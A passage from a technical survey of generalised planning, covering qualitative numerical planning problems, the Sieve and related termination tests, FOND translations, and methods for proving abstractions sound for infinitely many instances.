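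On the adversarial view, an opponent picks the outcome of each action, and a policy has to reach the goal whatever the opponent picks. This is too strict for a QNP. Suppose there is one number X, one action that lowers it, and the goal X = 0. The opponent can always pick the outcome in which X stays positive, so the FOND problem has no solution, even though repeating the action solves the QNP.

The fair view is too lenient because it accepts policies that may never terminate in the QNP. It assumes that an action applied infinitely often in the same state produces each of its outcomes infinitely often. A policy then solves the problem if the goal remains reachable from every state the policy can reach, which planners call a *strong cyclic* solution. Take the actions ⟨p, n > 0; ¬p, n↓⟩ and ⟨¬p; p, n↑⟩, which a policy has to alternate, and the goal n = 0. Under fairness, the first action must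 eventually bring n to zero. In the QNP, n can alternate between 2 and 1 forever, as happens when a gripper keeps putting the same block back on the target's tower.

Repeated decrements of X must thus end at zero if the run raises X only finitely often, but they need not if it raises X infinitely often.

### A fact about whole runs

Bonet, De Giacomo and colleagues (2017), in *Generalized Planning: Non-Deterministic Abstractions and Trajectory Constraints*, traced the problem to a difference between local and global structure. A projection captures the local structure of a class, meaning which single steps are possible. Each step of the endless run "still positive, still positive, …" occurs in some instance, since a lift leaves n positive whenever n was at least 2, but the whole run occurs in no instance. The projection leaves out the global fact that a finite quantity cannot fall for ever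 unless something raises it again.

One cannot recover this fact from the projection, because problems that violate it can have the same projection. Their example is a class with one whole number X, actions that raise or lower it by one, and the goal X = 0. If the lowering action in one of these problems is changed to raise X when X = 5, the projection stays the same, because both outcomes of lowering a positive X are still possible. But the policy "lower X while it is positive" then fails from any start at 5 or above, because X never gets below 5.

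Bonet, De Giacomo and colleagues therefore add the fact to the abstract problem as a *trajectory constraint*, a restriction on which infinite runs count. The constraint for X excludes runs in which actions lower X infinitely often but raise it only finitely often, and X is never zero from some point on. A policy solves the constrained projection if it reaches the goal on every run that the constraint allows. It then solves every instance whose runs all obey the constraint. The proof matches concrete and abstract runs step for step, as in the transfer theorem. Conversely, they prove that any policy that solves every problem in the class also solves the projection under some constraint. That proof uses the set of all observable runs of all the problems as the constraint, so it does not help someone who has to write a constraint down.

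In linear temporal logic, a language for statements about infinite sequences, the constraint for X is

◇□¬Inc ∧ □◇Dec → □◇(X = 0),

where □ means "always" and ◇ "eventually". It reads: if from some point on no action raises X, and actions keep lowering it, then X is zero again and again. Given such a formula, known synthesis methods can construct a policy automatically. The price is high, as the general problem is complete for doubly exponential time. QNP constraints are easier than this worst case suggests, because the automaton that a synthesis method has to build for them needs only exponentially many states in the number of variables. For a single variable it has five.

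### The Sieve

If someone already has a candidate policy, there is no need for synthesis. The 2011 paper introduced a test called the *Sieve*, which decides whether a policy for a QNP can run for ever. Bonet and Geffner describe it as follows:

1. Build the *policy graph*. Its nodes are the combinations of Boolean values and zero tests that the policy can reach, and its edges are the possible steps between them.
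2. Split the graph into *strongly connected components*, which are largest sets of nodes in which each node can reach every other.
3. Find a component and a number X such that some edge inside the component lowers X and none raises it. Remove the edges inside the component that lower X.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the graph has no cycle, in which case the policy terminates, or until no component and number qualify, in which case it doesn't.

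For the policy that clears a block, the graph has three nodes and three edges:

| From | Action | To | Effect on n |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬H, n > 0 | lift | H, n > 0 | lowers it |
| ¬H, n > 0 | lift | H, n = 0 (goal) | lowers it |
| H, n > 0 | put aside | ¬H, n > 0 | none |

The two nodes with n > 0 can reach each other, so they form a component. In this component, lift lowers n and no action raises it, so the Sieve removes the first edge in the table. The remaining edges lead from (H, n > 0) to (¬H, n > 0) and from there to the goal. They form no cycle, so the policy terminates.

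The nested loop with X and Y needs two rounds. In the first, only X qualifies, because a raises Y. Removing the edge on which a lowers X also removes the only increase of Y inside the loop. Y then qualifies in the second round, and no cycle is left.

Now take a policy that moves a block from one tower to another and back. Let n be the number of blocks above x and m the number above y, in the version of Blocksworld without a gripper, with the goal n = 0. A Boolean p records whose turn it is:

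- there = ⟨p, n > 0; ¬p, n↓, m↑⟩
- back = ⟨¬p, m > 0; p, m↓, n↑⟩

The run starts with p true and both numbers positive. The policy can reach three non-goal nodes: p with both numbers positive, ¬p with both positive, and p with n positive and m zero. Each can reach the others, so they form one component. Inside it, "there" lowers n and raises m, while "back" raises n and lowers m. Neither number qualifies, so the cycles remain and the Sieve rejects the policy. The rejection is correct, because from n = 2 and m = 1 the policy can go to n = 1 and m = 2 and back for ever. A planner that assumed fairness would have accepted this policy, because the goal stays reachable.

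The Sieve is sound and complete for QNPs. To see that it is sound, suppose it removes all cycles but some run is infinite. From some point on, the run visits only nodes that it visits infinitely often. Let e be the first edge the Sieve removed among those the run keeps using, and let X be the number that e lowers. Just before the Sieve removed e, all the edges the run keeps using lay in one component, and no edge in that component raised X. The run would therefore lower X infinitely often without ever raising it again, which is impossible.

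If a cycle survives instead, then there is a component in which every number that one edge lowers is raised by another. A run can go round the entire component forever if each increase is large enough to cover the decreases before the next one. The QNP allows increases of any size, so this run is possible.

The same test works for policies written as rules C ↦ E. A policy that passes is *structurally terminating*, meaning it cannot cycle on any instance, whatever its features stand for. A terminating policy is not necessarily correct. For example, the lift rule alone passes the Sieve but leaves a tower half cleared. Bonet and Geffner prove that a policy solves a QNP exactly when it terminates and is a strong cyclic solution of the translated FOND problem.

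### Repairing the translation

This theorem suggests solving QNPs by generating the strong cyclic solutions one by one and testing each with the Sieve. The method is complete but impractical. FOND planners usually look for one solution and are hard to adapt to produce all of them, and the number of candidates can be doubly exponential in the number of variables.

Bonet, De Giacomo and colleagues had tried in 2017 to build termination into the translation. They gave each number X a flag. Actions could lower X only while the flag was up and raise it only while the flag was down, and the flag could come down only at X = 0. Their paper stated a theorem that this was correct, under the restriction that each action lowers at most one number. The theorem is false, as Bonet and Geffner later showed with a forced loop of four actions:

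- the first lowers X;
- the second moves on to the next stage;
- the third lowers X until it is zero;
- the fourth raises X and returns to the start.

The goal is for X to be zero right after the first action. If X starts at 2, its values can cycle through 2, 1, 0 forever, reaching zero one stage too late each time. The flag comes down legitimately on every round, so the translation accepts the loop as a solution.

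The corrected translation replaces the flags with a stack. An action that lowers numbers is available only while at least one of them is on the stack, and no action may raise a number that is on it. The policy can take a number off the stack and push it back later, but a counter limits the pushes at each level. Lowering a number further down the stack resets the counters above it. A loop that repeatedly takes a number n off the stack, raises it and pushes it back will therefore run out of pushes unless it also keeps lowering some number beneath n. The order of the stack mirrors the order in which the Sieve would remove the numbers.

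Bonet and Geffner illustrate this with the two alternating actions from the fairness example, which lower and raise n. The translated problem has no solution. If the second action also lowers a number m that nothing raises, and m = 0 also counts as a goal, there is a solution in which m stays at the bottom of the stack while n is repeatedly added and removed above it.

The counters must be able to reach 1 + 2^N, where N is the number of variables in the QNP, but in binary this takes only N + 1 bits. The translated problem is therefore only polynomially larger than the original. A version of Q_clear with four abstract actions became a FOND problem with 20 Boolean variables and 16 actions, which a planner solved in 0.08 seconds. A QNP doesn't need the stack if its numbers can be ordered so that every action that raises one also lowers a later one, because every strong cyclic solution of the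 simple translation then terminates. The two-action version of Q_clear meets this condition because neither action raises a number.

Bonet and Geffner also gave a polynomial translation in the opposite direction, from FOND problems to QNPs. They concluded that deciding whether a QNP has a solution is EXP-complete, like FOND planning, so in the worst case it takes time exponential in the size of the description. The best earlier bound was exponential *space*, which may allow doubly exponential time. When a QNP is translated to a FOND problem, the solution uses the stack and counters as memory. Bonet and Geffner did not know whether every QNP that such a controller solves also has a solution without memory, but in their examples the memory was unnecessary.

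QNPs are still used as the abstract model for generalised planning. *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2026) relies on them and mentions a more recent solver, DSET (Zeng et al., 2022), which is based on a different kind of graph search.

### When the amounts are known

A policy that terminates with changes of unknown size also terminates when each change is a fixed amount, since fixed amounts are a special case, but the converse is not true. *Hierarchical Decompositions and Termination Analysis for Generalized Planning* (Srivastava, 2022) describes a three-step loop that lowers x by one twice and raises it by one once. Each round lowers x by one overall, and x cannot go below zero, so the loop must stop. The Sieve rejects it because the loop both lowers and raises x. Rejecting it is correct when the amounts are unknown, because the increase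 could outweigh the two decreases.

No test can always determine whether a plan terminates when its actions change quantities by fixed amounts. Loops that add and subtract exact amounts and test the results can simulate any computer program, so such a test would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. Some special cases are decidable, such as plans that iterate over a single numerical parameter, a result Srivastava credits to Hu and Levesque (2010).

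Srivastava's own test, GenSieve, adds up the changes along whole paths instead of looking at edges one at a time. Because nested loops produce infinitely many paths, GenSieve removes a node from each component, which breaks the component into smaller ones, and repeats this inside each of those. At every level it treats the inner components as single nodes. This leaves only finitely many round trips through the removed node to examine, along with the cycle-free paths that cross the component.

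If each of these paths lowers some number overall, and no path in the component raises that number overall, the policy terminates. Otherwise GenSieve looks for edges that any run can use only finitely often, deletes them and tries again. When it finds nothing more to delete, it returns "unknown".

Srivastava proves that a "terminating" result is always correct. An "unknown" result is not evidence of an infinite run, and it can depend on which nodes the test removes. For one policy with six control states, GenSieve returns "terminating" with one choice of nodes and "unknown" with another. The experiments include randomly generated policies with four to ten control states that the Sieve could not prove terminating but GenSieve could, within about two seconds. These are selected successes, so we can't infer from them how often the test misses a policy that terminates.

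### A faster test

The Sieve takes time polynomial in the size of the policy graph, but that graph can have 2ⁿ nodes for n features. In their 2025 paper, Bonet and Geffner avoid the graph and look only at the rules. A feature is *monotone* if no rule raises it or no rule lowers it, where making a Boolean true counts as raising it. A monotone feature can change only finitely often, given that every feature has a smallest and a largest value in each instance.

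Once a monotone feature stops changing, other features may become monotone. The rules that can leave a feature g unchanged fall into two groups, those that can apply when g = 0 and those that can apply when g > 0, and a rule may belong to both. A feature f is monotone *given* g if it is monotone within each group. A policy is *stratified* if every rule forces some feature to change and the features can be ranked so that those of rank 0 are monotone and every other feature is monotone given one of lower rank.

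The block-clearing policy passes the termination test. No rule raises n, so n has rank 0. The lift rule makes H true and the put-aside rule makes it false, so H is not monotone by itself. But put-aside is the only rule that leaves n unchanged, and it only makes H false, so H is monotone given n.

Bonet and Geffner's example is a robot with two grippers that moves balls from room A to room B. Let n be the number of balls in room A and m the number the robot holds, and let A be true when the robot is in room A. The rules are:

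- pick up: {n > 0} ↦ {n↓, m?}
- drop: {m > 0} ↦ {m↓}
- go to B: {A, m > 0} ↦ {¬A}
- return: {¬A, m = 0} ↦ {A}

No rule raises n. Of the three rules that do not change n, only "drop" changes m, and it lowers m, so m is monotone given n. The robot makes A false and then true again on every trip, but only "return" can change A when m is fixed at zero, and only "go to B" can when m is fixed above zero. A is therefore monotone given m, and the policy is stratified.

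Every stratified policy terminates. The features of rank 0 eventually stop changing. After that, a feature that is monotone given one of them can move in only one direction, so it also stops. The same argument applies to each higher rank in turn. Every rule forces some feature to change, so no rule can apply once all the features have stopped changing.

f can also depend on up to k features of lower rank, which gives *k-stratified* policies. The test's running time grows exponentially with k but polynomially with the numbers of rules and features. Bonet and Geffner's learning method uses k = 1 to produce only terminating policies. They note that some terminating policies are not k-stratified for any k. One example has two Booleans and three rules: {¬p, q} ↦ {p, ¬q}, {p, ¬q} ↦ {¬p} and {¬p, ¬q} ↦ {p, q}. Starting from ¬p and q, the policy stops after three steps. But the rules make each Boolean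 both true and false, so neither can have rank 0 and the ranking cannot begin. The Sieve accepts this policy immediately because its graph has no cycle.

The stratification test accepts more policies than the Sieve in another respect, because it assumes that every feature has an upper limit. A number that only rises must then eventually stop rising, whereas the Sieve as described above counts only decreases as progress. This matters for the Blocksworld policy in Geffner and Bonet's tutorial, where the ranking starts from a feature that counts the blocks whose supports are all in the right place. No rule lowers this count, so the original Sieve would reject the policy, though Srivastava and coauthors published a version in 2015 that also handles upper limits.

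Upper limits on feature values also limit how long a run can be. Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* that for each structurally terminating policy there is a polynomial q such that no run on an instance with N objects takes more than q(N) steps. Their features count objects or tuples of objects, measure distances, or combine such numbers by arithmetic, so each takes at most polynomially many values. A policy has a fixed number of features, so even deeply nested loops multiply only a fixed number of these limits.

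The same bound excludes some domains altogether. In Towers of Hanoi, the shortest plan for d disks has 2^d − 1 moves, which is over a billion for thirty disks, so no structurally terminating policy with such features solves the whole class. The puzzle still has a general solution, because the standard recursive method works for any number of disks. The one-rule policy of always lowering h*, the length of the shortest remaining plan, also passes the Sieve, but the theorem does not cover h* because it takes exponentially many values in this domain.

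## Proving an abstraction sound for infinitely many instances

The transfer theorem and the termination tests both assume that the abstract actions are sound. A short argument about towers and grippers showed this for the two actions of Q_clear, the class whose goal is to clear a target block. An abstraction with five features and eight actions needs a longer argument, and if a program has learned the features from samples, there is no existing argument to start from. Testing can't prove soundness, because the actions must be sound in every reachable state of infinitely many instances.

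Several methods reduce proving soundness for infinitely many instances to a finite check. Some produce a logical formula that a person or a theorem prover can try to prove, and others restrict the domain so that soundness follows from its form. All of them require some information about which states can occur.

### A formula for each abstract action

The 2019 paper by Bonet and colleagues that uses the edge-adding graph starts from a domain's action schemas and an abstraction. Every feature must be defined in first-order logic, which can state that all objects, or at least one object, have some property. For each abstract action, the paper's algorithm constructs a formula Φ, called the action's *guarantee*. In any state where the action's preconditions and Φ both hold, the abstract action represents at least one ground action. This follows from the schemas alone, so it is true even in states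 that no run could reach.

The theorem uses these formulas to define a class of instances. The abstraction is sound for every instance that fits its initial and goal conditions and whose reachable states all satisfy "if the preconditions hold, then Φ holds".

Their main example is Blocksworld without a gripper. Newtower(x, y) takes a clear block x off y and puts it on the table, and Move(x, y, z) takes x off y and puts it on another clear block z. The only feature, n, counts the blocks above a fixed block A, and the only abstract action is ⟨n > 0; n↓⟩. Let on*(x, y) mean that x is y or is somewhere above y. A block is then above A if it rests on some block y with on*(y, A).

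To find out when Newtower(z₁, z₂) lowers n, the algorithm compares the blocks above A before and after the action:

1. The action deletes on(z₁, z₂) and adds no "on" atom. A block x can therefore still be above A afterwards only if it rests on some y with on*(y, A), where x and y are not the pair z₁ and z₂.
2. No block may join the set. This is automatic here, because every block that passes the test in step 1 was above A already.
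3. At least one block must leave the set, so some block above A must fail the test. Only z₁ can.

Together with the precondition of Newtower, this gives

clear(z₁) ∧ on(z₁, z₂) ∧ on*(z₂, A) ∧ ∀y (on(z₁, y) ∧ on*(y, A) → y = z₂).

In words, z₁ is clear and rests on z₂, z₂ is A or is above A, and z₁ is above A only by way of z₂. The last condition is needed because the action schemas don't rule out a state description in which c lies on both b and d, each of which lies on A, even though a real block rests on one thing at a time. Taking c off b would then leave c above A by way of d, so n would not change.

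The formula for Move(z₃, z₄, z₅) places the same conditions on z₃ and z₄. It also requires z₅ to be clear and to be neither A nor a block above A, since otherwise the moved block would end up above A again. Φ is true exactly when some blocks satisfy either formula.

The tutorial by Geffner and Bonet describes an impossible state with A on B, B on C and C on A. C is above A, so n > 0 and the abstract action is applicable. No block in the ring is clear, so no choice of blocks satisfies Φ, and any instance that can reach this state is outside the class. Bonet and colleagues read their formula as a requirement that every tower end in a clear block, which rules out circular towers. Their algorithm derived the formula from only two schemas and the definition of n, and they knew of no other automatic method that could produce such a formula.

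The guarantee also correctly fails for the graph on two vertices s and t. There the abstract action adds an edge without changing whether a path leads from s to t. Its guarantee requires a missing edge from some z₁ to some z₂ such that if s leads to z₁ and z₂ leads to t, then s already leads to t. Once only the edge from s to t is missing, no missing edge meets this condition, and this is the state in which the policy gets stuck.

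A failed guarantee does not in general prove that an abstraction is unsound, because the formulas are sufficient conditions and may be stronger than soundness requires. Bonet and colleagues therefore derive necessary conditions too, assuming that each action either only adds elements to the set that defines a feature or only removes them. A single reachable state that violates a necessary condition proves the abstraction unsound. For the graph, their general method at first gave only the very weak condition that some edge is missing. The stuck state satisfies this condition, so checking it does not reveal the fault. After they added one more case to the method, the necessary condition became identical to the guarantee.

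### Why "above" forces an approximation

"Above" is the *transitive closure* of "on", the relation obtained by following "on" any number of times. No first-order formula can define it from "on" alone, roughly because a formula of fixed length can describe chains only up to some fixed length. Bonet and colleagues therefore add a primitive symbol for it, on*, to the language. This is enough to describe the current state, but the algorithm also has to express the new on* after an action in terms of the old relations, and first-order logic can't always do that.

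The algorithm therefore uses two formulas for each closure, S and N, both evaluated before the action. S is a sufficient condition for the relation to hold after the action, and N is a necessary one. For formulas without a closure, S and N coincide.

Their general rule for N ignores deletions. If an action adds one pair (u, v) to "on", then x may be above y afterwards if it was above y before, or if x was at or above u and v was at or above y. The rule for S is much cruder. If the action deletes any pair of distinct blocks, S shrinks to x = y, so we can no longer use it to confirm that one block is above another.

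This is not a problem for Q_clear, because a decrease in n requires only N. But suppose we add a second feature m, the number of blocks above another block B, and want an abstract action that lowers n and leaves m unchanged. The guarantee then requires a proof that every block above B stays there. The general rule for S can prove this only for a block directly on B, so the guarantee fails when B has two or more blocks stacked on it, even though unstacking a different tower leaves those blocks where they are. Bonet and colleagues leave the search for better rules to future work.

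Numerical features must be approximated too. First-order logic cannot, in general, compare the sizes of two sets, so a decrease counts only if the new set is a proper subset of the old one. An action that removed two blocks and added one would lower n without satisfying the formula. The method also excludes distance features, because the authors were unsure how to express them in first-order logic. This rules out the class with a truck and a package on a grid, at least as Francès and colleagues describe it.

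### The part about reachable states

The guarantee replaces one statement about all reachable states with another, that these states satisfy certain formulas. Bonet and colleagues construct the formulas but leave checking this to future work. For Blocksworld, they remark that the formula holds in all real instances, which is true, but they don't prove it by machine.

They do complete the argument for Gripper, a domain in which a robot with any number of grippers carries any number of balls from room to room. Four features record whether the robot is at the destination, how many balls are still elsewhere, how many balls the robot holds and how many grippers are free. For the abstract action that picks up a ball, the guarantee requires, among other things, that no gripper already holds the ball. The concrete action requires only that the ball be in a room, so the proof also needs the fact that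 a ball in a room is never in a gripper.

Such a pair of atoms, which can't both be true, is called a *mutex*, and planners can compute many mutexes in polynomial time. Bonet and colleagues report that mutexes are enough to prove the condition for all five abstract actions, which makes the abstraction sound for every instance of Gripper.

Mutexes cannot rule out every impossible state in Blocksworld. Any two of the atoms on(A, B), on(B, C) and on(C, A) can be true together in a real tower, but all three cannot. Excluding rings of every length therefore requires an invariant about whole chains of blocks.

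### Verification in the situation calculus

In 2022 Cui and colleagues built a system that sends soundness conditions to a theorem prover. They work in the situation calculus, a logic of action histories in which they had defined sound abstractions a year earlier. S₀ is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Relations that can change take a situation as an extra argument, so on(x, y, s) means that x is on y in s.

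A theory of a domain contains axioms about the initial situation and about when each action is possible. For each relation, it also has an axiom that determines the relation's value after any action. The Blocksworld in this paper has two actions, one that unstacks a block and one that puts the held block on the table. Its axiom for "on" is

on(x, y, do(a, s)) ≡ on(x, y, s) ∧ a ≠ unstack(x, y).

So x is on y after an action exactly when it was on y before and the action did not unstack it. The initial axiom requires A to be on the table, the gripper to be empty and at least one block to be above A. It does not fix the number of blocks, so the theory has models of every size, and anything that follows from the axioms is true in all of them.

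Such axioms allow *regression*, which rewrites a statement about the situation after an action as an equivalent statement about the situation before it. For example, "c is on b after unstack(d, c)" becomes "c is on b now", and "c is on b after unstack(c, b)" becomes false. Repeating this step turns any question about a program without loops into a question about the program's starting state. Cui and colleagues use two versions of regression, one for "some run of the program achieves φ" and one for "every run does", because the programs may choose freely among objects.

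They first prove an exact result: an abstraction is sound if and only if the concrete theory entails eight conditions. These conditions refer to every situation that translated abstract actions can reach, which takes them beyond first-order logic. To obtain conditions that a first-order prover can test, Cui and colleagues assume that each abstract action has a definite effect and that its translation contains no loop. They also replace "every reachable situation" with "every state that satisfies the *state constraints*", a list of formulas that the user supplies. Four tasks remain:

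- the concrete initial axiom must imply the abstract initial condition;
- the program for each abstract action must be executable exactly when the action's preconditions hold;
- each program must change the features as the abstract action specifies;
- the abstract goal must imply the concrete goal.

Theorem provers have no built-in way to count objects or take closures. For numbers, the system handles only changes of exactly one, translating "n falls by one" into "exactly one object leaves the set and no object enters it". For closures, it introduces a new relation to represent "above" after the action, with axioms stating that the relation is transitive and as small as possible. First-order axioms can't characterise a closure completely, so the prover may fail to prove a true condition, but it can't prove a false one if the axioms are true of the real relation.

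Cui and colleagues tested the system on seven classes with Z3, a solver that combines logic with arithmetic and similar theories. They gave it ten seconds for each task on an ordinary desktop computer.

| Class | Goal | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| ClearA | clear block A | 4.2 s |
| OnAB | put A on B, starting from different towers with blocks above both | 10.2 s |
| Gripper | move all balls to the other room with two grippers | 7.0 s |
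| Logistics | deliver goods with one vehicle | 6.0 s |
| GetLast | go through a linked list to its end | 3.5 s |
| FindA | find an element in a linked list | 3.5 s |
| Corner | reach the corner of a rectangular grid | 3.6 s |

Z3 proved all seven abstractions sound. Cui and colleagues wrote four of them by hand. The other three, for ClearA, OnAB and Gripper, came from *Learning Features and Abstract Actions for Computing Generalized Plans*, which learns abstractions from sampled transitions. It is therefore possible to learn an abstraction from a few instances and then prove it sound for every instance.

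The ClearA result depends on the domain. The goal condition n = 0 failed earlier because the gripper could pick up the target. Here the target starts on the table, and no action picks up a block from the table, so the gripper never holds it.

A positive answer is reliable only if the state constraints are correct, because the four tasks take them as given. If a reachable state violates a constraint, an unsound abstraction could pass. Constraints that are too weak let in impossible states, such as rings of blocks, and the prover may then reject a sound abstraction because of a state that never occurs. The system returns "False" when it can't verify one of the tasks, but this doesn't prove that the abstraction is unsound.

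### Numbers that change by exactly one

A *bounded QNP* is a QNP whose whole-number variables change by exactly one. Cui, Kuang and Liu published a verification method for such abstractions in 2023. Knowing the exact change makes soundness easier to verify, because a prover can check that one object left a set, but it also makes the abstract problem undecidable, as planning with exact numbers is in general.

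In *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2025) accept this limitation. Their termination test, like GenSieve, can accept loops that the Sieve rejects. It runs the Sieve first. If only simple loops remain, and each lowers some number more often than it raises it, the policy terminates. Otherwise the test returns "unknown".

### Bags of interchangeable objects

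Dong and colleagues' main result removes the need to verify abstractions one at a time. Their method constructs a bounded QNP from a single planning instance. They prove that if the domain has the right form, this abstraction is sound and complete for all instances with the same kinds of objects in different quantities.

In one example, all the balls start in room S, and some have to go to room A and the rest to room B. A single action pushes a ball from one room to another. Two balls in the same room with the same destination are interchangeable, so the method puts them in one *bag* and records only the bag's size in a counter. Three possible locations and two destinations give six counters. The general plan, which works for any number of balls, pushes balls bound for A from S to A one at a time until none are left in S, and does the same for B.

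The method can treat a type of object in this way only if the type is *baggable*, which takes two conditions:

- no predicate or action schema has two arguments of the type, since otherwise it could tell two objects of the type apart;
- the predicates about the type divide into groups such that exactly one atom from each group is true of each object.

In their version of Gripper, for example, balls are baggable because each is either in one room or in one gripper, and is either white or black. Grippers are also baggable because each is either free or holding one ball, and has either high or low energy. Rooms are not baggable because the action that moves the robot takes two rooms as arguments. The resulting plan therefore works for any number of balls and grippers, but only for the rooms in the original instance.

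The method counts each held ball together with its gripper, as a pair. Separate counters for held balls and occupied grippers would always have to be equal, and that equality cannot be stated in a QNP. Picking up a ball removes one ball from its bag and one gripper from the bag of free grippers, and adds one pair to a third bag.

A last condition ensures that each action changes the size of a bag by at most one. An action that repaints one ball and drains the energy of one gripper could violate this. If the ball is in a different gripper and the drained gripper holds a different ball, two pairs could leave the same bag at once. Dong and colleagues exclude such actions by requiring any action that changes both the ball's and the gripper's own properties to also change the predicate that links them. They call a baggable domain *proper* if all its action schemas meet this condition. Gripper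 is proper because the only actions that involve both a ball and a gripper are picking up and dropping the ball, which change whether the gripper holds it.

The goal condition of the abstraction lists the bags that must be empty. Every ball is always in exactly one bag, so if all the bags for wrong locations are empty, every ball is where it should be.

Blocksworld is outside the class. The predicate on(x, y) has two blocks as arguments, so blocks are not baggable, and the domain has no other type of object. Blocks in a tower differ in what is above and below them, and a bag would lose this information. The method therefore can't handle even clear(x), the standard first example of a sound abstraction.

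Dong and colleagues tested the method on nine domains. Constructing the abstractions was fast. The Nomystery problems averaged about 283 million ground actions, and the program reduced these to about 3,650 abstract actions in under seven seconds. Solving the abstractions was much harder. Within 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory, their solver succeeded only on small problems from Gripper, TyreWorld and Ferry, none with more than six numerical variables. It ran out of time or memory on the larger Gripper and Ferry problems and on every problem from the other six domains.

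Larger problems were not necessarily harder to solve. One Gripper problem with 7 balls and grippers and another with 22 produced the same abstraction, which the solver handled in about 0.02 seconds. A problem with one more room and more kinds of balls had 13 numerical variables instead of 4, and the solver ran out of memory. Soundness is no longer the difficulty for these domains, but most of them still have no general plan.

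### When a finite number of sizes is enough

Two earlier approaches prove a general plan correct without a separate proof that an abstraction is sound. *A Correctness Result for Reasoning About One-Dimensional Planning Problems* (Hu and Levesque, 2011; result first published in 2010) identifies a class of infinite planning problems, called *one-dimensional*, where a finite check determines whether a plan is correct for all instances. The plans are finite-state automata whose actions depend on what the agent observes.

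Belle's example of a tree of unknown thickness illustrates why this is possible. The plan is to chop until the tree is down. After one chop, a tree of thickness k + 1 has thickness k, and the plan is back in its initial state. So if the plan works for thickness k, it also works for k + 1, and checking the smallest tree is enough to show that it works for all the others. A plan with more internal states could behave differently for small and large trees, so one might have to check more sizes. But it has only finitely many internal states, so on a large enough tree it must repeat one.

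Hu and Levesque turned their result into a verification algorithm and used it to build a planner that efficiently generates plans proved correct for every problem size. Unlike Levesque's 2005 planner, it doesn't need a bound set by the user. However, the method is severely restricted because it covers only problems that vary in a single number. This excludes Gripper with arbitrary numbers of both balls and grippers, which varies in two.

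### Computing which instances a plan solves

In their 2010 paper, Srivastava and colleagues instead derive a looping plan from a single example and compute which instances it solves, as in their 2008 example with the van and the truck.

The method groups objects by *role*, the set of one-place predicates that are true of an object, such as "object at L1". An abstract state records whether a role has no objects, one object or more than one. It may also mark a relation as "perhaps true". Before an action that depends on such a relation, the method splits the abstract state into cases where the relation is definitely true or definitely false. Together, these cases cover every possible concrete outcome.

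In their introductory example, a truck carries objects away from location L1 one at a time until exactly one is left there. Each round of the loop removes one object, so if L1 starts with r₀ objects, r₀ − k remain after k rounds. The plan repeats the loop while more than one object is left and exits when exactly one is. It therefore exits after r₀ − 1 rounds, and the loop works for every r₀ greater than 1. A QNP would establish only that the loop ends, but this calculation also gives the number of rounds.

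The same calculation works for longer loops if each action changes every role's count by a fixed amount and the counts determine which branch the plan takes. Let R₀ be the list of counts at the start and Δ the total change over one round. The counts after k rounds are R₀ + kΔ. Because each branch compares a count with a constant and the counts change at a steady rate, comparisons that give the required results in the first and last rounds also do so in every round in between. The preconditions are therefore a short list of linear equations and inequalities, whatever the number of rounds.

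Srivastava and colleagues prove that both conditions hold in *extended-LL domains*, named after linked lists. In these domains, an object's role alone determines whether an action can change it. The class includes linked lists, many transport problems and some Blocksworld problems.

The program was tested on eight problems. One starts with a tower that has red blocks at the bottom and blue blocks on top, and the goal is a tower of alternating colours. The program generalised a plan for six pairs of blocks into one with three loops that solves every instance with at least four pairs. The total time per problem ranged from 7 to 89 seconds, but computing the preconditions took at most 0.02 seconds.

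In another of the eight problems, the agent must look at a block to learn whether it is green. The counts don't determine what the agent will see, so the second condition fails, and the computed preconditions are necessary but not sufficient.

The method can't handle nested loops or branches that rejoin a loop. It often misses the smallest instances, because the plan still contains a few rounds that the program did not merge into the loop. Like the other methods, it needs a description of the possible states, here given as hand-written *integrity constraints* such as "every crate has exactly one destination".

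### How far the proofs reach

Stein and colleagues judge that the 2023 verification method has proved soundness automatically only for simple domains or restricted sets of instances, such as clearing a single block, Gripper, and Logistics with one vehicle. The other results fit this description fairly well. The alternating tower is more elaborate but still one fixed pattern. None of these papers proves a general plan for Blocksworld with arbitrary goals, where the position of every block may matter.

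Checking a proof takes seconds, so computing power is probably not the main limit. The methods work when progress means moving objects one at a time out of a set that is easy to define. They have trouble with distances, relations between objects of the same type, and invariants about whole chains of objects, all of which are common in relational domains. In 2026 Stein and colleagues covered a wider range of domains by having a language model write both the general plan and its correctness proof, which the proof assistant Lean then checked.

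## What every guarantee assumes about the instances and the model

A proof that a general plan is correct takes as given a specification of which instances belong to the class and a set of action schemas describing what the actions do. If either description is wrong, the theorem is still true, but it applies to a different problem from the one somebody wants to solve.

### What a domain file leaves out

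A PDDL domain file fixes the predicates and action schemas, but it accepts any initial state written with those predicates. In Logistics, a domain about delivering packages by truck and aeroplane, a state may place a package inside an aeroplane and at an address at the same time. Müller, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning*, divide the missing information into two kinds. *Legality constraints* exclude states that make no sense, such as a block resting on itself. *Subset constraints* pick out the legal instances that someone cares about, such as those whose goal is a single tower. Both are usually contained in the code of a generator, a program that produces instances, so researchers have to define their class of instances as whatever that program can output.

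Leaving the class of instances unstated can hide a restriction that nobody chose. In the Satellite domain, satellites switch on instruments and take images. Müller and colleagues tested a program that a language model had written for this domain and a policy computed by a neural network. Both solved between 80 and 100 per cent of the instances from one generator. They then required every satellite to start with an instrument already powered on. The neural policy stayed near 100 per cent, but the program's coverage fell sharply, because it could fail from such starts and the instances used to develop it had included none. Stein and colleagues mention an earlier hand proof that a program from the same method solves every Satellite instance. The two results are compatible if the proof was about a different program, or about a class without such starts, but one can only settle this if the class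 is written down.

*The Universal PDDL Domain* (Haslum and Corrêa, 2024) shows that trying to avoid the question by demanding a general plan for every instance the file admits fails badly for some domains. The paper's domain has a single schema, apply(a), and its objects are the ground actions and ground atoms of another planning problem. The initial state lists what each of those actions requires, adds and deletes. A three-block Blocksworld problem becomes an instance with objects such as on_A_B and pickup_A, and any other PDDL problem can be encoded the same way once someone has listed its ground actions. Any general plan for this domain must therefore be a planner that works for every domain.

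### Rings and reachability

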